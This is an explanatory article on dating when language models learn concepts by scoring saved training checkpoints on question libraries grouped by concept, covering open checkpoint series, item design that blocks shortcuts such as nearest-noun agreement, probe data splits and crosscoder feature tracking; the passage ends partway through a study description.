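# Tracking what language models learn during training with question libraries organised by concept

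## What the method asks and what it needs

A language model learns over days or months of training on a large body of text, and its developers usually save copies of it along the way. Researchers can write a collection of questions, group them by concept, and test every saved copy on all of them. One group might cover subject-verb agreement, and another the capitals of countries. The scores for each concept form a learning curve, and researchers use these curves to try to work out what the model learned and when.

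### How a model trains, and where to look inside it

A language model is trained to predict the next token, and it repeats this exercise a very large number of times. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token probability $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$, which is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

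The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A fall of 1 nat means the model assigns the right token about 2.7 times the probability it did before. A fall of 2 nats means about 7.4 times the probability, for instance a rise from 5% to 37%. The training loss is the average over many tokens, and each training step adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) to push that average down a little. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known step, and anyone who has the file can run the model as it was then.

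The model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every token. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, released a model called Amber with its whole training history. Amber has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix called the output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for each of the 32,000 entries in Amber's vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities. A researcher with a checkpoint can therefore examine the model's answers or its hidden states.

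The builder of a question library chooses the concepts, writes questions for each, and then freezes the library, because a change in the questions could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model. The builder runs every question on every checkpoint, with the same wording and scoring rule. The scores are then averaged within each concept and plotted against the number of tokens the model had been trained on at each checkpoint. A library of 50 concepts with 200 questions each, run on 154 checkpoints, requires scoring 1.54 million questions for a single model.

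The literature uses the word "probe" for two different tools. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that probe a range of skills, meaning questions that the model has to answer. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a small classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's hidden states, without the model answering anything. Below, a question is an *item*, the collection of items is the *question library*, and a simple classifier trained on hidden states is a *linear probe*. A concept is *decodable* if a linear probe can predict it from the hidden states better than its controls can. It is *expressed* if it shows in the model's own answers, which need not be true of a decodable concept.

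### Why the average loss is not enough

Developers already have one learning curve, the training loss. It takes almost no effort to record and goes down fairly reliably, but it is a very poor guide to when a model learned a particular concept.

Suppose that a concept affects 0.1% of tokens, and that the model's loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats when it learns the concept. If nothing else changes, the average falls by

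$$0.001 \times 2 = 0.002 \text{ nats.}$$

The model now gives the right answer seven times its earlier probability on the relevant tokens, but the average loss has changed only as much as if every right token in the text had become 0.2% more probable. A rise in loss of about 0.002 nats on the other 99.9% of tokens would cancel the change. Even if someone noticed a fall of 0.002 nats in the average, it would have many possible causes. For example, twenty concepts could each have improved by 0.1 nats on their own 0.1% of tokens. A single fact about a small country would presumably account for far fewer than one in a thousand tokens.

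Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with how developers monitor expensive training runs. The loss falls smoothly even while the model acquires qualitatively different skills in sudden transitions. One explanation they discuss, the quantization hypothesis, is that a model acquires many separate skills one after another and the smooth curve is their sum. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, averaging the loss still hides sudden changes in individual skills.

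Ordinary benchmarks help only in part, because most of them mix skills. If a model stops improving on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the cause could be weak arithmetic, weak planning over several steps, or trouble understanding the question. Benchmarks can also move in different directions within one run, so a single average cannot represent them all. The LLM360 team ran four benchmarks on all 360 of Amber's checkpoints. Scores rose throughout on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and ARC (school science), but seemed to fall slowly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell at first and then rose. That early dip probably deserves little weight, since Amber finished at about 31% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

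### From "embryology" to open checkpoints

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) followed a model from random weights to its finished state. They had to train the model themselves, which took a million steps over eight days on one cloud processor and cost around 700 dollars. They picked ALBERT, a compact model that reuses the same weights in every layer, partly because they needed to store 1,000 checkpoints. ALBERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they could test facts with templates such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", leaving the answer blank. They also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to predict grammatical and semantic labels, so this early work already used both senses of "probe".

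Testing the intermediate copies showed that scores on some kinds of fact rose and fell during training, and that the finished model did not always score highest. Testing the final weights alone would not have shown this.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) credited this work and studied more systematically when a model acquires each type of knowledge during training. They found that RoBERTa, another model that fills in blanks, learned linguistic knowledge quickly and facts and common sense more slowly, but did not acquire reasoning stably.

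Lack of access held this work back. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) observed in *Pythia* that most research on training dynamics relied on models or checkpoints that outsiders could not obtain. Of the well-known public suites they compared, OPT offered 2 checkpoints for its least documented model, BLOOM 8 and GPT-Neo 30. Their own suite, also called Pythia, has 154 for every model. Its models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, and a tool reconstructs exactly which text went into each training step. An outsider could now run a question library over a whole training history without paying for the training.

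### The series that make the work possible

The LLM360 project followed at the end of 2023 with Amber and Crystal, each trained on more than a trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Larger fully open models came later. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on up to 5 trillion tokens and added a 32-billion version in March 2025 (Ai2, 2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of its successor, *Olmo 3*, together with the actual mix of training tokens. The Swiss project Apertus reached 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained *Apertus* on 15 trillion tokens, and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued the training with images and audio as well as text to produce *Apertus 1.5*.

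The largest open series as of late 2026 is K2-Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) launched it on 3 September, claiming "the world's largest fully open AI models in history". In an early model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, MBZUAI offered only the final weights of the biggest model and promised the rest. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), now links to 380 checkpoints across six models.

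| Series | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | about 300B | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | Public, with the order | Biderman and colleagues |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | 360, one per data chunk (about 3.5B tokens) | Public, with the order | Liu and colleagues |
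| Crystal | 6.7B | 1.38T | 143 (on average every 9.7B tokens) | Public, with the order | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | up to 5T (7B and 13B) | Public | Public | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9T, plus 150B to 200B in later stages | All intermediate ones public | Public, as the actual training mix | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T; version 1.5 adds 4T (8B) and 2T (70B) | Public, as branches of the model repository | Public, through scripts that rebuild it | Hernández-Cano and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
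| K2-Horizon | 6 sizes, 0.9B to 375B | 21.6 TB of data | 36 to 70 per model, from every training stage | Public | *K2-Horizon* |

Anyone who needs the exact order of the text in one of the last four families should check it for the particular run before relying on it.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date when a model learns a concept. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because van der Wal and colleagues found that models of this design begin to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, before the evenly spaced checkpoints start. Amber's first checkpoint comes after about 3.5 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,700 in Pythia. If Amber learned gender agreement at a similar pace, its checkpoints start too late to show when that learning began.

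Researchers also need a public record of the data order to check whether a checkpoint scored well on an item because the model had just read something close to the answer. The LLM360 team took 1,000 passages from each of Amber's 360 data chunks, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage, and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Checkpoints reproduced text from the latest chunk much better than text from older ones.

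Each series also has its own irregularities. The team training Amber skipped four data chunks that broke the loss calculation. Amber's optimizer, which keeps running averages to guide each adjustment, restarted whenever training resumed from a checkpoint, and the team saved some early checkpoints at reduced numerical precision. Crystal's training had three stages: about 345 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, then 927 billion of text and code, then 110 billion weighted towards Python and web code. A bend in one of Crystal's curves near a stage boundary may reflect the new data mixture. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon were also trained in stages.

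With a single run, researchers also can't measure how much the results depend on chance. *PolyPythias* adds nine runs with different seeds (the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the data order) at each of five sizes, and keeps 154 checkpoints for every run. The largest of those models has only 410 million parameters, because computing budgets were too small for both more seeds and bigger models.

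### The gap in scale and access

Most studies of this kind use models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, one of the broader ones, covers nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It samples about 20 checkpoints from each within the first trillion tokens of training. The paper reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, which is about right for Pythia's short runs, but 20 checkpoints spread over a full trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart.

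Storage is one likely reason why studies stay small. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, take up 758 GB. If its 68 checkpoints are all that size, the series comes to about 52 TB, compared with 1.3 TB for the 70 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. Running the questions on the larger model also takes more compute, though less than its parameter count suggests, because it is a mixture of experts and uses only 23 billion parameters for each token. By that measure, it is smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, which uses all of its weights for every token.

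An even larger open run is under way. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the end of pretraining. How useful the run is for this method will depend on whether its intermediate checkpoints become public and how closely spaced they are.

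Outsiders usually cannot apply the method to closed models, because developers sell access to finished versions through an interface and rarely share intermediate checkpoints. Models with open weights can lack these checkpoints too. In the LLM360 team's survey of releases up to late 2023, LLaMA, Llama 2, Falcon, Qwen and Mistral all came without them, and developers tended to disclose less about newer and more capable models than about older ones. Xu and colleagues still describe fully open models in 2026 as increasingly rare, and as less capable than models released with only their weights. *Crystal (2024)* notes that without public checkpoints, only those who can afford to pretrain a model can study how it learns.

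## Writing the questions for one concept

Grammatical number is a convenient concept to test because English marks it on both the noun and the verb. A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" has to continue with "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests checkpoints of Pythia on 320 unfinished sentences written on this pattern. That set is the running example below.

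### Deciding what counts as the concept

The builder starts by defining the concept clearly enough to decide which cases belong to it. For grammatical number, the definition could be that the subject of a sentence is either singular or plural and the verb has to match it. Linguists also use "number" for pronouns and for pairs such as "this" and "these", so a learning curve from questions based on this definition covers only part of the concept.

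Most libraries narrow their concepts in a similar way. In *BLiMP*, a widely used collection of English grammar items, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wanted the two sentences of each pair to be the same length. Ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) usually makes a sentence shorter, so they tested only a special case of it within noun phrases.

The builder also has to decide what counts as the absence of a concept. For grammatical number this is easy, because a subject that isn't plural is singular. For ambition, the absent cases could show laziness or be unrelated to ambition. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and asked for absent cases that were unrelated to the concept. A linear probe trained on their ambition data therefore learns to separate ambition from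 unrelated text rather than from laziness.

The researchers needed several rounds to settle each definition. They wrote a draft, had a language model produce examples without showing it the draft, and labelled the examples independently. Then they looked for features they had relied on but not written down. After two or three rounds, they defined envy as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the subject lacks and wants. Even so, agreement was imperfect when four annotators labelled a few hundred examples of ambition and envy, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 for each concept (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Grammatical number needs far less of this work, which is probably one reason so many studies begin with grammar.

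### Closing off the shortcuts

He and colleagues took 20 nouns, such as "key", "book" and "student", in both singular and plural form. They followed each form with eight fixed phrases, such as "to the cabinet", which gives

$$20 \times 2 \times 8 = 320 \text{ items.}$$

Each prompt stops where the verb would begin. The correct answer is "are" for half the items and "is" for the other half, so a checkpoint that always picks the same word scores 50%. Each phrase also follows as many singular subjects as plural ones, so the phrase alone doesn't predict the answer. Both answers are single tokens, so the scorer can compare them by taking the difference between two numbers (the margin).

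If one answer is correct more often than the other, a change in the model's general preferences can look like learning. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch and tested them every 100 steps. Accuracy on items with plural verbs rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on singular items dropped and then rose. The models began with a bias towards plural verbs. On a set with 80% plural items, a model that always chose the plural would have scored 80%, and it would have looked as if the model had learned agreement and then forgotten it.

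A model can also get many sentences right by matching the verb to the noun just before it. The phrase between the subject and the verb is there to make this shortcut fail. The table shows how four simple rules would do on the four possible combinations.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Match the subject | Match the nearest noun | Always "is" | Always "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | right | right | right | wrong |
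| The keys to the cabinet | are | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| The key to the cabinets | is | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | right | right | wrong | right |

Matching the verb to the subject is the only strategy that scores above 50% across all four rows. He et al. used singular nouns in all eight phrases, so their set contains only the kinds of item in the top two rows. Matching the nearest noun still scores 50% on those items, but it gives the same answers as always choosing "is". The top two rows are enough to find out when agreement appears, but finding out what the model was doing before then requires all four.

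Each row also needs its own score. Evanson and colleagues scored items separately when they tested agreement across a nested clause, as in "The author that the senators admire likes". Their models scored above chance overall, but not on the items where the two nouns differed in number. Someone who saw only the overall average would have wrongly concluded that the models had learned the rule. GPT-2 large, which OpenAI had trained on far more text, got more than 75% of such items right.

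For a harder test, He and colleagues wrote 2,000 items with more varied nouns, prepositions and verbs. The subject and the intervening noun differ in number in 966 of them, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would score about 52%. They also wrote two sets with relative clauses. In all of these sets the subject is the first noun of the sentence, so a model could score 100% by matching the verb to the first noun. That shortcut would fail on prompts such as "Behind the cabinets, the key". Matching the nearest noun would succeed on those prompts, but neither shortcut would succeed on both those prompts and the existing sets.

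Wrong answers need to be chosen as carefully as right ones. For one set of questions on capital cities, He and colleagues took each wrong answer from the top of a fixed list, so the wrong answer was Paris for most countries. A checkpoint could answer most of those questions correctly just by giving "Paris" a low score. They also built a version with 24 countries and five randomly drawn wrong capitals for each. The fully trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia answered every question in both versions correctly, so any effect of the repeated "Paris" would show only earlier in training.

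### Splitting and freezing the set

Researchers can score a model's answers without training anything on the items. If they use a linear probe, they have to train it, and its accuracy means little unless they test it on items that weren't in its training set.

"Keys" occurs in eight of the 320 items. If the builder split the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, almost every noun form in the test set would also appear in the training set. The linear probe could then do well by memorising which of the 40 noun forms are plural. He and colleagues kept all items with the same noun in the same fold (a block of items held out together). Each noun accounts for 16 items, so with five folds the probe would train on 16 nouns and be tested on 64 items that use four new nouns.

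The same study shows how accuracy can be inflated when related items appear in both the training and test sets. He and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the rows of Pythia's output layer, one row per token, to predict categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. When they split the tokens at random, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in the training set, such as "dog" and "Dog". When they kept variants together, median accuracy in the finished 160-million-parameter model fell only from 87% to 84%. But accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, dropped to 50% at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens were variants of just 14 words, and this overlap had produced its entire apparent learning curve. So even when the average effect is small, the curve for a single concept can be badly wrong.

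Even grouped folds can have too much in common. He and colleagues also asked which of two numbers is greater, using 1,000 pairs, each in both orders, and keeping both orders in the same fold. A linear probe scored 86% on a model that had random weights and no training. Some individual numbers still appeared in both the probe's training pairs and its test pairs, so the probe had probably learned that 84 tends to be the larger number and 5 the smaller. Keeping every number in the test pairs out of the training pairs would prevent that.

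The builder then freezes the set by fixing the wording, the correct and wrong answers, the folds and any worked examples in the prompt. The builder should check every model family's tokenizer before doing this, because a word that is one token for Pythia may be two for another model.

Choosing items by how the finished model behaves is riskier. For one analysis, He and colleagues kept only capitals whose names were single tokens and whose output-layer rows at the final checkpoint were similar in length to those of their wrong answers. This left 26 of 30 countries, and a different model could have left a different set. Dropping the items that the finished model gets wrong would be worse, because the curve would then end high whatever the model had learned.

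### Four sources of items

Builders can write pairs of sentences, take labelled text from a corpus, fill in templates, or ask a language model to write the questions. These methods overlap. BLiMP, for example, consists of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one small respect) made from templates.

| Source | Example for grammatical number | What the builder controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
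| Minimal pairs | "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | Almost everything except the word that differs | Whether one of the two words is simply more common |
| Labelled corpora | Nouns in real text, marked singular or plural | The labels | How often each label occurs, and in what surroundings |
| Templates | "The [noun] to the cabinet" | Vocabulary, word order and balance | Whether the result holds for other wording |
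| Language-model generation | Varied sentences with singular or plural subjects | Topic and rough structure | Wrong labels and giveaway words |

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. Its generator draws on more than 3,000 vocabulary entries tagged with grammatical features, so it can pick verbs and objects that fit together. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to judge five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs. Individual judges agreed with it 88.6% of the time, which gives a rough idea of a good score for a model.

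A model can sometimes choose the right sentence in a closely matched pair without knowing the grammar being tested. Warstadt and colleagues also ran a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. It scored 60% on subject-verb agreement but almost 80% on irregular verb forms, where GPT-2 scored 84%. A checkpoint that scores 80% on irregular forms may therefore have learned little more than short word sequences.

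Templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference between them still reflects grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for sentences with implausible meanings and too little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues' argument deals reasonably well with the implausible meanings. It does not address the lack of variety, which matters because 1,000 pairs from similar sentence frames provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

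Any template can produce many items from a few words or prompts, so the item count can be misleading. The 320 agreement items use only 20 different nouns, and in another of He and colleagues' sets, 2,000 items share at most 97 prompts. Error bars that treat every item as independent will be too narrow.

Labelled corpora offer far more natural variety. In a part-of-speech corpus, annotators have marked each word of real text as a noun, a verb and so on, and in a named-entity corpus they have marked the names of people, places and organisations. These corpora suit linear probes well because each word already has a label.

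But the builder can't control what existing text contains. Nouns far outnumber interjections, and most English names can be identified by their capital letter. In ordinary prose the noun nearest the verb usually has the same number as the subject, so with unedited sentences a model could often answer correctly by matching the verb to the nearest noun, the shortcut that the cabinet example blocks. Warstadt and colleagues describe earlier work that made pairs from Wikipedia by switching the number of the verb. This keeps the natural wording, but it works only for agreement.

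Some labels also have too few examples. For their WordNet categories, He and colleagues kept a word only if at least 60% of its entries fell in a single category, and they kept a category only if it had at least 20 usable tokens. Ten of the 45 categories had fewer, including weather verbs, which had only one.

### Items written by a language model

Concepts such as envy have no fixed grammatical form, so templates are of little use. Abdelwahab and colleagues took passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. Both versions followed the structure of the original, but only one contained the concept. For ambition, one pair begins "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". The four datasets each contain between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

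The generator didn't always follow its instructions, so the team used a second prompt to have the language model label every example again. Its labels matched human ones in 98% of test cases for ambition, 93% for envy and 92% for investigation and democracy. The team kept only pairs whose members received opposite labels, which also balanced the data. They also removed pairs that named the concept or used a close synonym, such as "aspire" for ambition. They used 70% of the examples to train linear probes, 10% to tune them and 20% to test them.

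They tested the datasets on seven finished models from three families: Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In the abstract, they count each family as one model. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the last layer detected ambition with 92% accuracy. With randomised labels or inputs, accuracy fell to about 50%.

Another of their results suggests that the answer can still largely be predicted from the wording. They averaged the vectors that Llama 3 assigns to the words of an example before its layers process them in context. A linear probe on that average was 87% accurate, so knowing which words occur, without their order, is almost enough to predict the answer. Removing "ambition" and "aspire" still left many other words related to ambition.

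Longer texts were harder to solve this way. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences showed the concept. A running average over all the words no longer tracked the concept, but the hidden state of the latest word still did. So the layers seem to add something that the short examples mostly don't require.

Because the study did not use checkpoints, it can't show when any model learned these concepts. The datasets are public, so someone could run them on checkpoints from a series like Pythia or Olmo 3. An early rise in the ambition curve might then only mean that the model had learned what individual words mean. Given the 87% result, a builder could drop the pairs that a classifier based only on word counts gets right.

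### Items built from simpler ones

Some abilities appear to be made up of others, and a library can include items for both the combined ability and its parts. Liu and colleagues designed their 2026 suite of 91 tasks this way, with 53 simple tasks and 38 composites, though their published list shows only 48 of the simple ones. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and another is to turn "b" into "B". A composite task combines both steps, so the answer to "run" is "RUNNING".

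Liu and colleagues made each composite by chaining simple operations, so they know which operations it depends on. A researcher can therefore check whether models learn those operations before the composite, as they mostly do. Eight composites change the form of a word and then its case or letter order. Another 22 translate a word and then alter the result or pick out a letter, and eight combine operations such as reversing a word and taking its first letter.

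Short answers also let researchers score small models and early checkpoints. A weak model can't write a usable essay or solve a long problem, so its score on such tasks would stay at zero even while it was acquiring many of the abilities involved. An answer like "running" is only one word, and a few examples in the prompt show what kind of answer to give. Liu and colleagues kept the tasks simple enough that a billion-parameter model could eventually solve them. Choosing between "is" and "are" is easier still because the model only has to prefer one of two words, but guessing then scores 50%.

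If a question has a single correct answer, a program can mark every checkpoint's answers the same way by comparing text. But requiring an exact match can be too strict. For example, one item asks where a mat is and expects "the kitchen", so the program would reject "kitchen".

The tasks also vary greatly in size, from 1,000 items on working out which of two people received an object to ten on basic arithmetic and five on ignoring irrelevant text. With five items, one lucky answer raises the score by 20 percentage points.

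The simple tasks don't always test quite the same operation as the composites. The capitalisation task has 26 items, one for each letter, whereas "RUNNING" requires capitalising a whole word. A checkpoint could pass the simple task and fail the composite because whole words are harder to capitalise than single letters, even if it had no trouble combining the two steps.

Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks and may not match how a model solves them. Training text contains many capitalised words, so a model could go from "run" to "RUNNING" without forming "running" first.

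Some items allow an even simpler shortcut. One composite task is to translate "hello" into Spanish and give the first letter of the translation, which is "h" for "hola". Copying the first letter of "hello" gives the same answer. In the French version, the answer is "b" for "bonjour", so copying fails. In all three cases where a composite emerged before both of its parts, one of those parts was the first-letter task. Such shortcuts would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible. A builder could prevent this shortcut by keeping only words whose translation starts with a different letter.

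## Choosing which concepts the library covers

The 320 items about keys and cabinets can help to date when a model learned number agreement, but they can't show that it was also learning to close brackets or to expect a surname after "Mr". A library gives curves only for the concepts someone thought to include, and those curves don't show which concepts are missing. Coverage can mean at least three things, and a list of concepts can do well on one and badly on another.

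### Breadth, depth and loss share

A library's breadth is the range of domains its concepts cover. A few items each on grammatical agreement, capital cities and arithmetic make a broader library than three hundred grammar tests.

Depth is the number of distinct cases within one concept. For agreement, these include a verb right after its subject, a verb separated from its subject by a relative clause, and irregular plurals such as "octopi". Models may learn these cases at different times. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found hints that a billion-parameter Pythia model handled irregular plurals after about 1 billion tokens and distracting clauses only by about 4 billion. If a library covered just one of these cases, its date for "agreement" would depend on which case the builder had picked.

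Loss share is the fraction of the model's actual improvement that the listed concepts account for. Take two checkpoints and some text that neither has trained on, and let $T$ be the set of tokens where at least one listed concept bears on the right answer. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in loss on token $i$ from one checkpoint to the other, then

$$\text{loss share} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \in T} \Delta_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} \Delta_i}.$$

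The concept from the earlier example affects 0.1% of tokens and lowers the loss by 2 nats on each, so if the average loss fell by 1 nat, it accounts for 0.2% of the improvement. Fifty such concepts on separate tokens would account for 10%. The formula usually overestimates the list's share, because it counts all the improvement on those tokens, whatever the cause.

A long list of grammar tests can have a small loss share, especially early in training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compared Pythia's early predictions with counts of how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. The predictions soon matched those counts, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable from the counts alone. A model that predicts each token only from the one before it scores 50% on the cabinet items, so the agreement curve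 would stay flat while the loss was falling fastest.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure a quantity related to loss share. For each of 12 concepts, they train a linear probe, note which directions in the hidden state it uses, and compute the fraction of the loss gradient's squared length that lies along those directions. This gradient shows how the loss would change if the hidden state moved slightly, so a large fraction means the loss is sensitive to changes along the directions that encode the concept. In the billion-parameter Pythia, from step 64 onwards, the fraction was larger for the real concept than for a control with random labels in 90% of measurements across layers and checkpoints.

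That is decent evidence that the 12 concepts matter to the loss, but it doesn't give their loss share. A concept with 17 labels uses 16 directions, and 16 random directions out of this model's 2,048 would capture about 0.8% of the squared gradient. Even if the concept's directions captured four times that much, about 97% of the squared gradient would lie elsewhere. The loss can also be very sensitive to a direction along which the model has stopped changing, so sensitivity doesn't measure improvement.

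### What three published lists leave out

| List | Concepts | How a checkpoint gets its score | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12 tasks: five on how often tokens occur or occur together, four on syntax, three on types of names, nouns and verbs | Linear probes on hidden states | Facts, arithmetic, reasoning, anything longer than a sentence |
| Evanson and colleagues | 96 linguistic tests, mostly of grammar | Whether the model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability | Vocabulary, narrative structure, pragmatics, world knowledge |
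| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 91 tasks: 53 simple and 38 composite | Whether a short answer matches exactly | Long answers, tasks too hard for a billion-parameter model, composites that involve more than a single word |

The number of entries in a library is a poor guide to its breadth. Evanson and colleagues' list of 96 tests is eight times as long as Wang and colleagues', but 67 of its tests come from BLiMP. Six more, from BIG-Bench, all test subject-verb agreement, from simple sentences up to verbs inside long nested clauses. The list is therefore deep on agreement but narrow overall. (Their appendix describes only 86 tests, so the exact make-up of the 96 is unclear.) Wang and colleagues' tasks range more widely, from how common a token is to the kind of thing a noun refers to, but they have little depth. For instance, they combine every part of speech into a single score.

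The list by Liu and colleagues is probably the broadest of the three, since it covers arithmetic as well as language, but its composites all manipulate single words. They can show when a model learned to translate a word and capitalise the result, but not when it learned to combine two facts from a paragraph.

A concept on the list may also produce no usable learning curve because the model never learns it. All 48 of Evanson and colleagues' small models ended above chance on only 64 of the 96 tests, while GPT-2 large was above chance on 93. The list therefore covers about a third fewer concepts for the small models, and the missing ones are presumably harder. A builder who wants to compare model sizes should count the concepts each model learned as well as those on the list.

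### Finding features without a list

Researchers can also look for patterns in the hidden states first and name them afterwards. A hidden state with 768 numbers can carry many more than 768 patterns, as long as only a few are present at any one token. Each pattern, or *feature*, adds a vector in its own direction to the hidden state. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these features for several sets of hidden states at once. Crosscoders first appeared in 2024 in the research publication Transformer Circuits Thread, and later studies applied them to checkpoints.

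The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same text through every chosen checkpoint $\theta$, and record the hidden state $a^{\theta}(x)$ at one layer for each token $x$.
2. Combine the hidden states from all the checkpoints into one shared list of feature codes, $f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the codes to zero, so only a few features are active on any token.
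3. Rebuild each checkpoint's hidden state from the shared codes, using a separate decoder for each checkpoint: $\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$. Column $i$ of the decoder is the vector that feature $i$ adds at that checkpoint.
4. Adjust all the matrices so that the rebuilt states are close to the real ones, while keeping down a penalty that grows with each active feature's code multiplied by the length (norm) of its decoder column.

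The penalty makes the decoder norm track a feature's growth over training. Suppose feature $i$ is active on plural nouns, and the model doesn't yet represent plurals at step 100. A long decoder column for step 100 would make the rebuilt state worse and add to the penalty, so training the crosscoder shrinks that column nearly to zero. By step 5,000 the model represents plurals, so the column for that step helps rebuild the state and stays long. Plotting the norm against the training step then shows the feature growing, even though nobody wrote a question about plurals.

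How the penalty combines checkpoints also matters. The original crosscoder work adds up the norms, and discusses the square root of the sum of their squares as an alternative. If a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint, a leftover norm of 0.1 at another adds 0.1 to the plain sum but raises the root only from 1 to about 1.005. The plain sum therefore pushes small leftovers towards zero much harder. Transformer Circuits Thread suggests the square-root version only where features specific to one layer or model are unimportant, but for dating, those features are the main interest.

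### Two studies of features across checkpoints

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 800 million tokens of text and 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The dictionaries had 6,144 to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These features mostly carry information about single tokens, which even an untrained model maps to distinct vectors. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different points later in training. Most of them then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found the same onset with two other seeds, with a GPT-2 model and with a different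 set of texts.

The decoder norm is an indirect measure, so it was checked with linear probes. For each feature and checkpoint, a probe predicted from the hidden state whether the feature was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of -0.87. The norm therefore seems a reasonable guide to how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature.

They also looked for the features behind agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", which have the same structure as the cabinet items. Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark the phrase after the subject, or the end of that phrase, formed later, and the largest contribution alternated between these two kinds. Removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance. A builder who had listed "plural noun" and "agreement" would probably not have thought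 to add "end of the phrase after the subject", so the method can find gaps in the library's depth.

Bayazit and colleagues compared fewer checkpoints and tied the features to a task from the start. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time, from billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They picked checkpoints where agreement accuracy jumped or the hidden states changed noticeably. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

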